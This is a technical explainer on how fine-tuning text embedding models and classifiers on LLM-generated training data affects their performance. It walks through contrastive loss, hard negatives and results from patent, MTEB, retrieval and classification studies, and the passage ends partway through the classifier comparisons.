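# How training on LLM-generated text can degrade text embeddings

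## How are text embeddings learned, and what counts as synthetic training text?

A text embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, that represents a piece of text such as a sentence or a document. It typically contains a few hundred to a few thousand numbers. The model that computes it is called an encoder, and developers train it to give texts with similar meanings vectors that are close together. A computer can then compare two texts by comparing their vectors. Much of modern search works this way, including the search step that supplies chatbots with documents.

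An encoder needs many examples of texts that belong together, and collecting them from people is slow and expensive. Large language models (LLMs) can write them cheaply and in bulk. The developers of the Qwen3-Embedding encoders, for example, had an LLM write 150 million pairs of texts (Zhang, Zhang et al., *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings*, 2025). But an encoder trained only on LLM-written text often does worse on human writing than one trained on real examples, and in some experiments it does worse than it did before the extra training.

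Real text is text that people wrote in the setting where the embedding model will be used, such as the questions customers type. Synthetic text is text that a language model generated as training data.

### From text to vector

Most encoders begin as a pretrained language model, a neural network that has learned general patterns of language from a very large body of text. The model produces one vector for each token (a word or a piece of one), and a pooling step reduces these to a single vector for the whole text. Some encoders average all the token vectors, while others keep only the first or only the last. Keeping the last is usual when the network processes text strictly from left to right, because only the final token's vector can then carry information about the whole text.

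The pretrained network alone gives usable but mediocre embeddings. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, improves them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues describe a common two-stage recipe. The model first trains on a huge, noisy collection of pairs that already exist on the web, such as a page's title and its body or a post and a comment on it. It then trains on thousands to millions of cleaner pairs for particular tasks. Synthetic text can enter at either stage. The Qwen3-Embedding developers used the 150 million synthetic pairs in the first stage and a filtered 12 million in the second.

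To compare two embeddings, people mostly use cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors ranges from −1 to 1 and doesn't depend on their lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96.

Most work on embeddings concerns four uses. In retrieval, a system embeds a query and returns the documents whose vectors are nearest to it. In classification, a small model predicts a label from the embedding. Clustering groups nearby texts without using labels, and similarity tasks test whether the cosine between two sentences' embeddings agrees with human judgement of how close the sentences are in meaning. The standard benchmark, MTEB (the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), covers all four and more, and its original English version has 56 datasets.

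### The contrastive loss, worked once

Contrastive training pulls matching texts together in the embedding space and pushes non-matching ones apart. The usual formula for it is the InfoNCE loss. Take a query $q$, a matching text $d^+$ (the positive) and some non-matching texts $d^-_1,\dots,d^-_N$ (the negatives). Let $s$ be the similarity of two embeddings and $\tau$ a small constant, the temperature. Then

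$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{s(q,d^-_i)/\tau}}$$

Suppose the query is "how long does a passport renewal take". The match is a passage giving processing times, and the two non-matches are a passage about the renewal fee and a bread recipe. The encoder currently gives these passages cosine similarities to the query of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1, and the temperature is 0.1. Dividing by the temperature gives 8, 7 and 1, and the exponentials are about 2,981, 1,097 and 2.7. The match's share of the total is 2,981/4,080, or 0.73, so the loss is −log 0.73, about 0.31.

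Training pushes each negative away from the query in proportion to its share, which is 0.27 for the fee passage and 0.0007 for the recipe, a ratio of about 400 to 1. If a second recipe replaced the fee passage, the loss would fall to 0.002. The encoder would then learn almost nothing from this query, although it still cannot tell fees from processing times very well.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the probability of picking the true match from a set of candidates. *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018) introduced the loss in this form and derived that a perfect learner's exponentiated score for a text would be proportional to the text's probability as a match for the query divided by its probability as a draw from the pool of negatives. The training data therefore determine what "similar" means. When an LLM has written both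 the matches and the negatives, both probabilities describe LLM text, and nothing in the loss ties the score to the text people write.

### Where the negatives come from

Training proceeds in batches of many query-match pairs, and each query can treat the other queries' matches as its non-matches. These in-batch negatives require no additional text, which is one reason developers like very large batches (32,768 pairs for an encoder called E5). However, most of them are easy to distinguish from the true match because they have nothing to do with the query.

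*When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard negative as a document that seems relevant to a query but doesn't satisfy the need behind it. People usually find hard negatives by running an existing search system and taking high-ranking passages that nobody has marked as correct. *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval* (Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt, 2026) reports how much they help on MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. Results are measured by MRR@10, the average over queries of one divided by the rank of the first correct passage, counting only the top ten. Training with random in-batch negatives gave 0.261. Hard negatives from a keyword search raised that to 0.299, and repeatedly using the encoder itself to select hard negatives during training raised it to 0.330.

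Annotators mark only a few passages per query, so many of the high-ranking "non-matches" that this mining selects are good answers. The loss pushes these false negatives away just as hard as it pushes the fee passage. Wischounig and colleagues cite an estimate, from the work on a retriever called RocketQA, that 70% of top-ranked unmarked passages are really matches. *ARHN* (2026) adds that such mislabelled passages can pull training in contradictory directions and make it less stable and less accurate.

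An LLM can write hard negatives, which in principle avoids the problem because the prompt can specify exactly how each passage should fail to match the query. But Zhang, Li and colleagues found that adding such negatives naively often made retrieval worse.

### Which part of the example is synthetic

Write a training example as a pair $(x,y)$. For a classifier, $x$ is a text and $y$ its label. For contrastive training, $x$ is a pair of texts and $y$ records whether they match. Real examples follow some distribution $P(x,y)$ and synthetic ones another, $Q(x,y)$. Each splits into two factors:

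$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x),\qquad Q(x,y)=Q(x)\,Q(y\mid x)$$

$Q$ can therefore differ from $P$ in two ways. In covariate shift, the distribution of texts differs, so $Q(x)\neq P(x)$. *Synthetic Data Generation Using Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a classifier trained only on clean, coherent LLM text may struggle with real user text, which is full of typos and slang. In concept shift, the labels differ for the same text, so $Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$, as when an LLM labels a sarcastic review as praise.

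If synthetic data differs from real data only in its texts, giving more weight to the synthetic texts that look most like real ones can help, but reweighting texts can't correct wrong labels. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users* (2026), on LLM-simulated consumer panels, cites an example of wrong labels from survey research. An earlier team fitted the same regressions to simulated answers and to real answers from the American National Election Studies. They found that 48% of the coefficients differed significantly, and 32% of those had the opposite sign.

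Which factor an LLM disturbs depends on the job its user gives it, and there are four common jobs. (*A Survey on Data Synthesis and Augmentation for Large Language Models* (2024) draws similar lines, between labelling data, reworking existing data and creating new samples.)

**Labelling real text.** People wrote the text and the LLM supplies only the label, so the data follow $P(x)\,Q(y\mid x)$. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, fine-tuned the same small classifier on human labels and on labels from two LLMs. On film reviews the source of the labels hardly mattered: 93.8% accuracy with human labels, 93.3% with labels from the smaller LLM. On product categories accuracy fell from 96.3% to 66.1% with the smaller LLM's labels and to 92.7% with the larger one's. They explain the loss by splitting the classifier's expected error in two, using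 the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With $\hat P$ for what the classifier learns, and every term referring to labels given texts,

$$\text{error}\approx \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)\big]$$

More LLM-labeled training data shrinks the second term but not the first, which depends only on how the LLM assigns labels.

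In retrieval, the "label" is the pairing of a query with a passage, and an LLM can also find pairs that human annotators missed. In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (2025), Thakur, Zhang and colleagues used LLMs to recheck hard negatives, passages that resemble a match but are labeled as non-matches, and relabeled those that did match. Two retrieval models trained on the relabeled data gained 0.7 to 1.4 points on BEIR, a standard collection of retrieval tests.

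In paraphrasing, an LLM rewrites a particular human text, and the rewrite keeps the original's label. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) used a typical prompt for patents, with instructions to preserve all technical meaning, to change vocabulary, sentence structure and organisation, and to keep the result classifiable under the same categories. The wording is synthetic, but the subject matter comes from the human text. The label stays correct only if the rewrite preserves whatever made it correct. In contrastive training, a paraphrase can also serve as the match for its own original, which makes the pairing synthetic too.

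In **full synthesis from a label**, the user first fixes the label $y$, and the LLM then writes a text $x$ to fit it. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) uses a version of this prompt called "Naive", which contains only basic instructions for the task and the average length of the human texts. The text is synthetic, and so is its pairing with the label, because no person has checked that they match.

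LLMs can also generate whole training examples for encoders. *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025) reproduces a widely copied pipeline that does this. An LLM generates task descriptions, then writes an instruction, a query, a match and usually a hard negative for each one. All the text comes from the LLM, and its output also determines which texts count as matches. In milder versions, the LLM writes only the query, and the passage is real.

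In **full synthesis guided by real examples**, the prompt also contains a few human texts. Lago and colleagues add two, using the same two throughout each dataset. Yousefiramandi and Cooney add three real patents from the target categories. The examples should bring $Q(x)$ closer to $P(x)$, but the output is still wholly synthetic, and the rest of the prompt can move it further away. In the patent experiments, only one of the four prompts was for a patent; the others were for a list of questions and answers, a structured summary and a comparison with rival inventions.

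| Use of the LLM | Text | Label | Pairing of texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling real text | Real | Synthetic | Synthetic, if the LLM judges what matches |
| Paraphrasing real text | Synthetic wording, real content | Carried over | Carried over, or synthetic if the paraphrase is the match |
| Full synthesis from a label | Synthetic | Fixed by the prompt, unchecked | Synthetic |
| Full synthesis guided by real examples | Synthetic, with real models to follow | Fixed by the prompt, unchecked | Synthetic |

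Lu and Smith point out that when unlabelled real text is plentiful, labelling it is in theory better than generating text and labels together, because it leaves the distribution of texts, $P(x)$, unchanged. This assumes the labels are equally good either way, which they may not be, since it is easier for an LLM to write a text that fits a given label than to label a muddled real one.

### Scores, and two meanings of "degrade"

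Three scores recur in the experiments. For retrieval, nDCG@10 adds up the relevance of the top ten results, giving less credit to lower positions, and divides the sum by the total for the best possible ordering. For classification, micro F1 pools the decisions on all labels and takes the harmonic mean of precision (the share of assigned labels that are correct) and recall (the share of correct labels that the model assigned). Macro F1 computes the same score for each label separately and averages the results, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

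Micro F1 and macro F1 can differ widely. When Yousefiramandi and Cooney trained a classifier called ModernBERT on 165 real patents with 64 possible labels, it reached a micro F1 of 0.314 and a macro F1 of 0.033. Most of the labels had only two or three examples, and the classifier had learned little beyond the common ones.

"Degrade" can mean that a model does worse after training on synthetic text than it would have after training on real text, or that it does worse than it did before fine-tuning. Both happened in one experiment in the patent study. Yousefiramandi and Cooney tested a small ready-made encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, on real patents, counting two patents as relevant to each other when their labels overlapped enough. The encoder scored an nDCG@10 of 0.783 before fine-tuning and 0.868 after fine-tuning on about 95,000 pairs of real patents. Fine-tuning on about 100,000 synthetic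 pairs instead lowered the score to 0.756, or to 0.706 when the generating LLMs were given only the 165-patent sample.

If the synthetic pairs had produced a score of 0.82, the model would have degraded only in the first sense, because training would have helped, but less than real text does. A developer with no real text to train on would still have gained from it. A score of 0.756 means that the developer should not have trained the encoder on the synthetic pairs at all, so the second claim is stronger.

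The second claim also depends on which model the training starts from. Training can make a finished encoder much worse, but it is much harder to worsen a bare pretrained network, which nobody has yet trained to place similar texts together. A new classifier that has not been trained on its labels has no meaningful earlier score to compare against. Both claims concern a single round of training on synthetic text, unlike model collapse, in which generative models lose variety and accuracy as developers train them over successive rounds on generated data.

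## Do embedding models get better or worse when trained on LLM-written text?

Training on LLM-written text has turned plain language models into good general-purpose encoders, but it has also made already trained encoders worse. The result depends largely on which model training starts from and how much of each example the LLM wrote.

### A patent encoder that got worse

The clearest case of damage is in the patent study by Yousefiramandi and Cooney. They use patents on assistive technology from a World Intellectual Property Organization collection. There are 64 possible labels: six broad ones, such as Hearing and Mobility, and 58 narrow ones, such as Cochlear Implants and Autonomous Wheelchairs. The models' input is only each patent's title, abstract and first claim. The full training set has 9,566 patents, and they also cut it to 1,409, 781 and 165 to imitate a shortage of real text.

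Six open LLMs with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters wrote the synthetic texts, using the four kinds of prompt described earlier, filled in with different labels and real examples. Each LLM answered every prompt three times, and a simple scoring rule kept the answer with the best length, structure and variety of words. After filters removed short texts and near-copies, 22,000 to 28,000 synthetic texts per LLM remained for the 165-patent set.

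For the embedding test already mentioned, they fine-tuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B on pairs of texts that share at least one label. They then took 1,000 real test patents as queries and had the encoder rank the real validation patents for each. A patent counted as relevant to a query if their label sets $A$ and $B$ had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.3:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Suppose one patent carries the labels "Hearing" and "Cochlear Implants" and another carries "Hearing" and "Non-invasive Bone Conduction". They share one label out of three, so $J$ is 0.33 and each counts as a correct match for the other, even though only one of the devices needs surgery. The test therefore rewards an encoder for grouping patents from the same technical area. A patent examiner looking for one particular earlier invention needs much finer distinctions, which Yousefiramandi and Cooney say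 they did not test.

On this test, training on real pairs raised the encoder's nDCG@10 from 0.783 to 0.868, while training on synthetic pairs lowered it to 0.756, or to 0.706 when the LLMs had only the 165 patents to draw on. The average reciprocal rank of the first relevant patent rose from 0.880 to 0.908 with real pairs and fell to 0.857 and 0.817, respectively, with the synthetic ones.

Fine-tuning on real pairs helped, so fine-tuning itself can't be the problem. Yousefiramandi and Cooney conclude that the gap between synthetic and real text "corrupts learned representations", but the scores don't establish that. They did not examine the tuned encoder's vectors to see, for example, whether the vectors had bunched together. Ranking scores can also fall because an otherwise sound encoder has learned a slightly wrong idea of which patents are similar.

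Several ordinary defects in the synthetic pairs could have misled the encoder. Some labels may be wrong. Two synthetic texts count as a matching pair if their prompts asked for the same label, so an LLM that strays from the label creates a false match. LLM judges rated the fit between texts and labels at about 4.2 to 4.5 out of 5, which suggests that gross errors are uncommon, but no patent expert checked. The genre may also be wrong, since three of the four prompts didn't ask for a patent. The synthetic texts are also 40–70% shorter than real patents and name their labels more often. Depending on the LLM, 79–91% of them contain the name of at least one label, compared with 50% of the real patents in the smallest set. An encoder trained on such pairs can match two texts by a shared phrase like "cochlear implant", but many real patents with that label won't contain the phrase.

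The score of 0.706 has a further ambiguity. There was no run on real pairs from the 165 patents alone, so comparing 0.706 with 0.868 mixes two changes: from real text to synthetic, and from 9,566 source patents to 165. Real pairs from so small a set might have done badly too. The fairer comparison is 0.756 with 0.868, where both kinds of pairs go back to the same 9,566 patents, and there the synthetic pairs still lose by a wide margin. (Real and synthetic pairs together scored 0.869.)

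### An encoder trained only on synthetic text

Two years earlier, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) had reported nearly the opposite in *Improving Text Embeddings with Large Language Models*. They built the widely copied pipeline described earlier, in which GPT-4 invented tasks, such as finding a company's financial reports from its stock ticker, and wrote examples for them. The prompts covered retrieval, classification, sentence similarity and translation, and randomly varied the query's length, clarity and language. This produced 500,000 examples, a quarter of them from the cheaper GPT-3.5-Turbo, with 150,000 different instructions in 93 languages. They fine-tuned the language model Mistral-7B in fewer than 1,000 steps.

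The table gives MTEB scores out of 100 for Mistral-7B after training on different data. The first three rows are from Wang and colleagues. The last is from *Understanding the Influence of Synthetic Data for Text Embedders* (2025), by Springer, Adlakha and colleagues, who trained the same base model only on public datasets.

| Training data | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Sentence similarity | Average, 56 datasets |
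|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 78.2 | 50.5 | 46.9 | 81.2 | 63.1 |
| Synthetic and MS MARCO | 78.3 | 49.9 | 52.2 | 81.2 | 64.5 |
| Synthetic and 13 public datasets | 78.5 | 50.3 | 56.9 | 84.6 | 66.6 |
| Public datasets only | 75.6 | 44.3 | 54.7 | 81.4 | 63.1 |

The synthetic-only model averaged 63.1 without any human-labelled examples, matching GTE-large, one of the better encoders of 2023. On retrieval, however, it scored 46.9, below GTE-large's 52.2. Adding the real MS MARCO queries and passages raised its retrieval score by 5.3 points and changed little else. Adding the remaining public datasets raised retrieval by another 4.7 points. Real data made almost no difference to classification and clustering.

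The last row shows the comparison that Wang and colleagues didn't run, and it has the same average as the first row. Training on public data gave better retrieval, while training on synthetic data gave better classification and much better clustering. The comparison is imperfect because the two teams used somewhat different training settings and the public set was three times as large. Still, these results don't suggest that synthetic text degraded the encoder.

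Part of the retrieval gap may come from familiarity with the test. *Linq-Embed-Mistral Technical Report* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) lists the public datasets used to train the Wang model, and at least five of them (MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, FEVER and Quora) also supply retrieval tests in MTEB. The model trained on real data had therefore been trained on similar questions from the same sources. This is a legitimate advantage of real text, which is useful because it resembles what the model will be used on. But it makes the gap weaker evidence of how the two kinds of data would compare on a collection that neither model had seen.

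Several differences may explain why synthetic text alone made a good encoder here and a worse one in the patent study. Mistral-7B was a bare pretrained network and had little embedding ability to lose, while Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was already a finished encoder. GPT-4 wrote each match to answer a particular query, while the patent pairs are texts that happen to share a label, which is a much looser relation. The 150,000 tasks in 93 languages also cover a far wider range than 64 labels from one area of the patent system, though MTEB tests a far wider range too. The strength of the generating LLM is probably a minor factor, even though the patent study used none larger than 12 billion parameters. When Springer and colleagues repeated the Wang pipeline with an 8-billion-parameter LLM, its data worked nearly as well as data from a 70-billion-parameter one.

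Choi and colleagues followed the same strategy with GPT-4-Turbo and catalogued flaws in the generated data. Some passages contained the query word for word, or an explanation of why the passage was a good match. Some hard negatives answered the query, and others repeated the matching text verbatim. The sentence-similarity data often repeated the same subjects, such as quantum computing and the quick brown fox. Short texts had few names of people, places or films and little colloquial language. In the translation data, translations that were meant to be wrong were often correct alternatives.

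These errors are in the pairing as much as in the style. Choi and colleagues rewrote the prompts, filtered the output with a teacher model and replaced some generated negatives with mined ones. Their encoder scored 60.2 on retrieval, compared with 56.9 for the model by Wang and colleagues. They credit better synthetic data, but they also filtered the human-labelled data and added a collection of scientific papers to it, so the synthetic data may not account for the whole 3.3-point gain.

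### What synthetic examples add to real ones

Most developers use synthetic data as a supplement. To find out what it contributes, Springer and colleagues generated two sets of nearly 500,000 examples, one with Llama-3.1-8B and one with Llama-3.1-70B, and added each to about 1.5 million examples from public datasets. The MTEB average rose every time:

| Base model | Public data only | With data from the 8B LLM | With data from the 70B LLM |
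|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 58.3 | 63.4 | 63.3 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 63.1 | 65.0 | 65.5 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 66.9 |

The smallest base model gained the most, and the cheaper data did almost as well as the 70B model's data at a fifth of the cost. The gains were uneven, though. With the 70B model's data, Mistral-7B v0.2 gained 3.7 points on clustering and lost 0.5 on retrieval. The synthetic examples also made the training set a third larger. The table shows that adding them was better than adding nothing, but without a run that adds 500,000 more real examples instead, it can't show that synthetic text was better than more real text.

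They then asked which part of the synthetic data did the work. The pipeline sorts examples by the lengths of the two texts in a pair. A long-short example resembles classification: the query might be a notice about a data breach, the match "high risk" and the negative "medium risk". A short-long example resembles search, with a brief query and a full document. Short-short and long-long pairs are two texts of the same kind. With four categories, each either in or out, there are $2^4=16$ possible training sets, and they trained a model on every one, always together with the public data $D$. The influence of a category $S$ is the average score of the eight models that had it minus the average score of the eight that didn't:

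$$I(S)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{P\ni S}\mathrm{perf}(D\cup P)\;-\;\frac{1}{8}\sum_{P\not\ni S}\mathrm{perf}(D\cup P)$$

Here $P$ runs over the 16 combinations. Unlike simply adding one category to the public data, this design averages over the other data in the mix, so a category can't look useful because of one lucky combination. A two-sided *t*-test checked whether each influence differed from zero.

For Mistral-7B v0.2 and the data from the 70B model, long-short examples raised classification scores by 6.65 points and clustering scores by 1.19. Short-long examples raised reranking (reordering a short list of search results) by 0.27 and lowered sentence similarity by 1.34. Short-short examples had no significant benefit for any kind of task. The clustering improvement from long-short examples was significant on only two of the eleven datasets, one built from Stack Exchange posts and one from arXiv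 papers.

The complete synthetic set raised the same model's classification score by only 1.6 points over public data, from 76.7 to 78.3, much less than the 6.65-point gain from long-short examples. Both figures could be correct if the other synthetic categories, used without long-short examples, lower classification well below the public-data score. Much of the long-short gain would then come from reversing that drop. This is an inference from the averages, but it fits the trade-offs that Springer and colleagues describe. If it is right, the choice of synthetic categories matters more than the modest overall gain suggests.

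The lack of benefit from short-short data may reflect how little of it there was, since there were about 154,000 short-long examples and 108,000 long-short ones but only about 20,000 in each of the other two categories. Also, with four data categories and seven kinds of task, about one of the 28 tests should come out significant by luck. But similar trade-offs appeared with Qwen2-1.5B and with the data from the 8B model, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

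### Human and LLM-written queries for the same passages

In the work described so far, the LLM wrote both texts in each training pair. For search, developers often have the LLM write only a query for each real passage, so the encoder trains on the kind of documents it will later search.

Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of Many Queries*, compared LLM-written queries with human ones on the same 80,000 MS MARCO documents. For a passage about Results-Based Accountability, a management method, the human query was "what is rba". An LLM given a few examples to imitate wrote "What is RBA and how does it help communities?" They tested three published prompting methods (InPars, SAP and DRAMA) and their own prompt, with one query per document. The table shows nDCG@10 scores, out of 100, for the Contriever encoder. TREC-DL consists of web searches over MS MARCO passages, BRIGHT requires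 reasoning to connect a query to a document, and the multi-hop tests require evidence from several documents.

| Training queries | TREC-DL | BEIR | BRIGHT | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 41.7 | 28.7 | 3.8 | 39.7 |
| Human | 57.5 | 40.4 | 7.1 | 50.4 |
| InPars | 56.3 | 41.3 | 7.8 | 52.7 |
| SAP | 53.5 | 41.4 | 9.5 | 52.6 |
| DRAMA | 49.6 | 37.4 | 9.4 | 50.7 |
| Feng and colleagues' prompt | 52.9 | 41.4 | 8.6 | 52.8 |

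Every set of synthetic queries improved the encoder a great deal. Human queries worked better on TREC-DL, where the test queries come from the same kind of users as the human training queries. On the other benchmarks, the synthetic queries mostly worked slightly better, with the exception of DRAMA on BEIR. Results were similar with a second encoder, RetroMAE. The comparison slightly favored the human queries, because Feng and colleagues used them to choose the learning rate for all the runs.

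Human-written training text can differ from what a system's users type. MS MARCO queries are real examples of what people type into a web search engine, but users of a system that answers questions about the plot of a novel may type something closer to an LLM's full sentences than to those queries.

Feng and colleagues also had an LLM write five queries for each document. On NovelHopQA, a multi-hop test with questions about novels, queries that differed in content and format gave much better results than rewordings of the same sort of question (62.1 against 52.3). On 2WikiMultihopQA, another multi-hop test, the rewordings did better (66.3 against 63.2). Variety helped most where the test queries contained many meaningful words. The reported correlations between the two were 0.95 and above, but each is based on only four datasets, so the pattern needs more testing.

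In a smaller comparison in *Teaching Dense Retrieval Models to Specialize with Listwise Distillation* (2025), human and LLM-written queries worked about equally well as training data. The encoder, E5-unsupervised, had been trained on pairs from the web but not fine-tuned. On one year's TREC-DL queries, it did better after training on LLM-written queries than on human ones, provided that the LLM had seen three examples. On the next year's, training on human queries gave the best nDCG. Before training, a filter removed every query whose own passage didn't rank first in the search results, which left 56,000 of 200,000 human queries and 96,000 of the LLM's. This makes sense because the LLM wrote each query with the passage in view, while people typed the MS MARCO queries before anyone had picked a passage for them. Synthetic queries can therefore match their passages better than human ones do,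 even if their wording is less natural.

The results are less encouraging in specialised fields. *Learning to Select* (2026) describes models that predict which dimensions of an existing embedding matter for a given query. When trained on LLM-written queries, these models recovered a substantial part of the gain from human labels on MS MARCO, but little of it on SciFact and NFCorpus, two small scientific and medical collections. This is indirect evidence about embeddings, because the encoder stayed fixed.

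Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Synthetic Data Generation with Fine-Grained Relevance Control*, ran a more direct test on search for Chinese short videos. They started with about 207,000 query-document pairs that people had graded for relevance from 0 to 3, and added synthetic queries. The encoder was Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, as in the patent study. When an LLM wrote the additional data from a prompt alone, the retrieval score barely changed (71.4 to 71.5), and the encoder's average precision in telling relevant pairs from irrelevant ones fell from 69.5 to 67.3. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the generating LLM on real queries from the platform and discarded outputs whose relevance didn't match the intended grade. With those data, average precision rose to 70.8 and retrieval to 72.0. A larger, 4-billion-parameter encoder showed the same reversal. The documents were LLM-written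 in every condition, because an LLM had to turn each video's captions and speech into a description. The conditions differed in the synthetic queries and how well they fitted their documents.

The effect also depends on the encoder that training starts from. In *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three strong finished encoders, BGE, GTE and Arctic, to specialise each one for a particular collection. Llama-3.1-8B wrote questions, claims, titles, keywords and search queries for real passages from that collection, and a strict filter kept only those whose passage ranked first. Fine-tuning on them with the usual contrastive loss lowered nDCG@10 in 17 of 18 combinations of encoder and test set. GTE fell from 75.5 to 71.2 on SciFact and from 48.7 to 45.1 on FiQA, a set of financial questions. The same training improved E5-unsupervised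 on five of six test sets, in one case from 60.6 to 75.0.

Tamber and colleagues removed most of the damage by changing the loss while keeping the LLM's queries. The new loss uses a cross-encoder, a slower model that reads a query and a passage together and scores how well they fit. The cross-encoder scores the top 20 passages for each query, and the encoder learns to reproduce the whole distribution of scores (listwise distillation). In the passport example, the contrastive loss treats the passage about renewal fees as simply wrong. A cross-encoder can rate it above the bread recipe and below the passage on processing times, and the encoder learns that ordering. With this loss and a small share of the contrastive one, 15 of the 18 scores were higher after training than before.

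The success of the repair depended on the quality of the teacher. On four other collections, including the fact-checking sets FEVER and Climate-FEVER, the cross-encoder ranked passages less well than BGE itself did, and distillation made BGE worse on all four. Its score on FEVER fell from 86.3 to 80.0. Tamber and colleagues didn't fine-tune the finished encoders on human queries with the contrastive loss. If doing so had lowered the scores too, the decline would not be due to synthetic text. The patent study did make that comparison and found that real pairs raised the score of a finished encoder. It is therefore better evidence against synthetic pairs, despite its crude measure of relevance.

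Negatives are the one part of a search training example where LLM writing has a consistently poor record. Sinha (2025), in *Don't Retrieve, Generate*, fine-tuned a small encoder, DistilBERT, with hard negatives from four LLMs of 4 to 30 billion parameters. Across ten BEIR datasets, training on these negatives gave worse results than training on passages mined from the real collection by keyword search or a cross-encoder. Larger LLMs didn't reliably write better negatives, and the 14-billion-parameter model beat the 30-billion one. Mined negatives have the advantage of being the actual passages the encoder will have to reject when people use it, which is hard to imitate.

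### The same patents in a classifier and in a search index

Yousefiramandi and Cooney also used their synthetic patents to train classifiers and to expand a search index, with opposite results. Adding them to the 165 real patents raised the micro F1 of the BERT-for-Patents classifier from 0.120 to 0.702, though simply repeating the real patents raised it to 0.678. Adding them to an index of 13,667 real patents lowered nDCG@10 from 0.525 to 0.360 with an unchanged PatentSBERTa encoder, and from 0.648 to 0.416 with a second encoder.

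The two results conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different uses of synthetic text. A classifier uses the synthetic texts only in training, whereas an index keeps them, so each one competes with the real patents for a place in the top ten. The index result therefore shows the effect of adding synthetic text to a searchable collection, and doesn't directly measure how training on that text affects an encoder.

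Some of the loss comes from dilution, because a larger index contains more wrong answers. Yousefiramandi and Cooney give conflicting figures for how much the index grew. They report adding 22,000 to 28,000 texts, which would roughly triple it, but also put the growth at 40–50%. To keep the size fixed, they replaced real patents one for one with synthetic texts until half the index was synthetic. The score was then 0.451, a loss of 0.074 instead of 0.165.

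Even that remainder isn't due only to synthetic text. Yousefiramandi and Cooney removed patents that may have been correct answers to some of the queries, and no encoder can retrieve a missing document. They acknowledge this and treat the control as a weak check. A cleaner check would use only the queries whose relevant patents all remain in the index.

They had expected genre to explain much of the harm, since question-and-answer lists and comparisons don't belong in a patent index. So, of the generated texts, they kept only those from the prompt that asked for a patent. The score still fell from 0.513 to 0.358, or about 30%, though elsewhere they give the drop as 26%. If the four prompts had produced similar numbers of texts, this filter removed about three quarters of the additions, and therefore most of the dilution, yet the loss was nearly as large as before. One possible reason is that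 an imitation patent is more likely than a list of questions to outrank real patents, because its vector is closer to theirs.

The filter applied only to the index. Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B was not fine-tuned again using only pairs of patent-style texts, so genre could still explain some or all of its drop from 0.783 to 0.756.

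## Do classifiers trained only on LLM-written text do worse?

Classifiers trained only on LLM-written text usually score lower on human writing than classifiers trained on the same amount of human text. The gap is small when the label is clear-cut, as with news topics, and often large when it is a matter of judgement, as with sarcasm. Including real examples in the LLM's prompt usually shrinks the gap, and it can disappear when there are only about a hundred real texts to train on.

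Most of these experiments fine-tune an encoder together with a small output layer, so the training text changes the encoder's embeddings as well as the classifier's predictions. The scores don't show how the embeddings changed.

### Equal amounts of human and synthetic text

In the most recent comparison, from September 2026, Lago and colleagues had six open LLMs imitate three English datasets that people had written and annotated. The first contains sentences from film reviews, labelled with one of five grades of sentiment. The second contains tweets, each labelled with one or more emotions. The third contains web texts, with each word labelled with its part of speech and its grammatical link to another word. Lago and colleagues removed near-duplicates and made each synthetic set the same size as the human one, which often meant generating 3 to 25 times as many texts as they needed. They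 then fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019, on each set and tested it on human text.

The table gives results for a prompt that included six human examples of varying difficulty. The scores are accuracy for sentiment and parts of speech, the Jaccard overlap between predicted and correct emotions for emotion, and the share of words with the right link and link type for parsing. The last column shows the sentiment classifiers' scores on Yelp reviews. A dash means that the LLM couldn't produce usable data.

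| Training data | Sentiment | Emotion | Parts of speech | Parsing | Sentiment (Yelp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 40.7 | 38.6 | – | – | 38.9 |
| Olmo-3 7B | 43.0 | 26.4 | 71.9 | – | 37.6 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 40.4 | 40.8 | 82.2 | 8.5 | 38.7 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 37.2 | 36.8 | 73.1 | – | 46.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 38.3 | 38.4 | 80.5 | 24.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 41.6 | 43.2 | 83.9 | 35.9 | 53.9 |
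| Human | 58.1 | 59.0 | 93.0 | 93.2 | 57.1 |

The parsing scores reflect the LLMs' weakness at grammatical annotation more than the sentences they wrote. Each LLM annotated its own sentences, and about 28% of the annotations needed structural repairs before they formed valid trees.

Sentiment needs another explanation, since any of these LLMs can write a positive review. The human training sentences may have done well because they came from the same collection as the test. The Yelp column partly removes that advantage, but five of the six synthetic sets still trail by 10 to 20 points. The sixth, from the largest Gemma, trails by only 3.2, but that model's data from three other prompts scored between 44.6 and 48.7, so the small gap may be partly luck.

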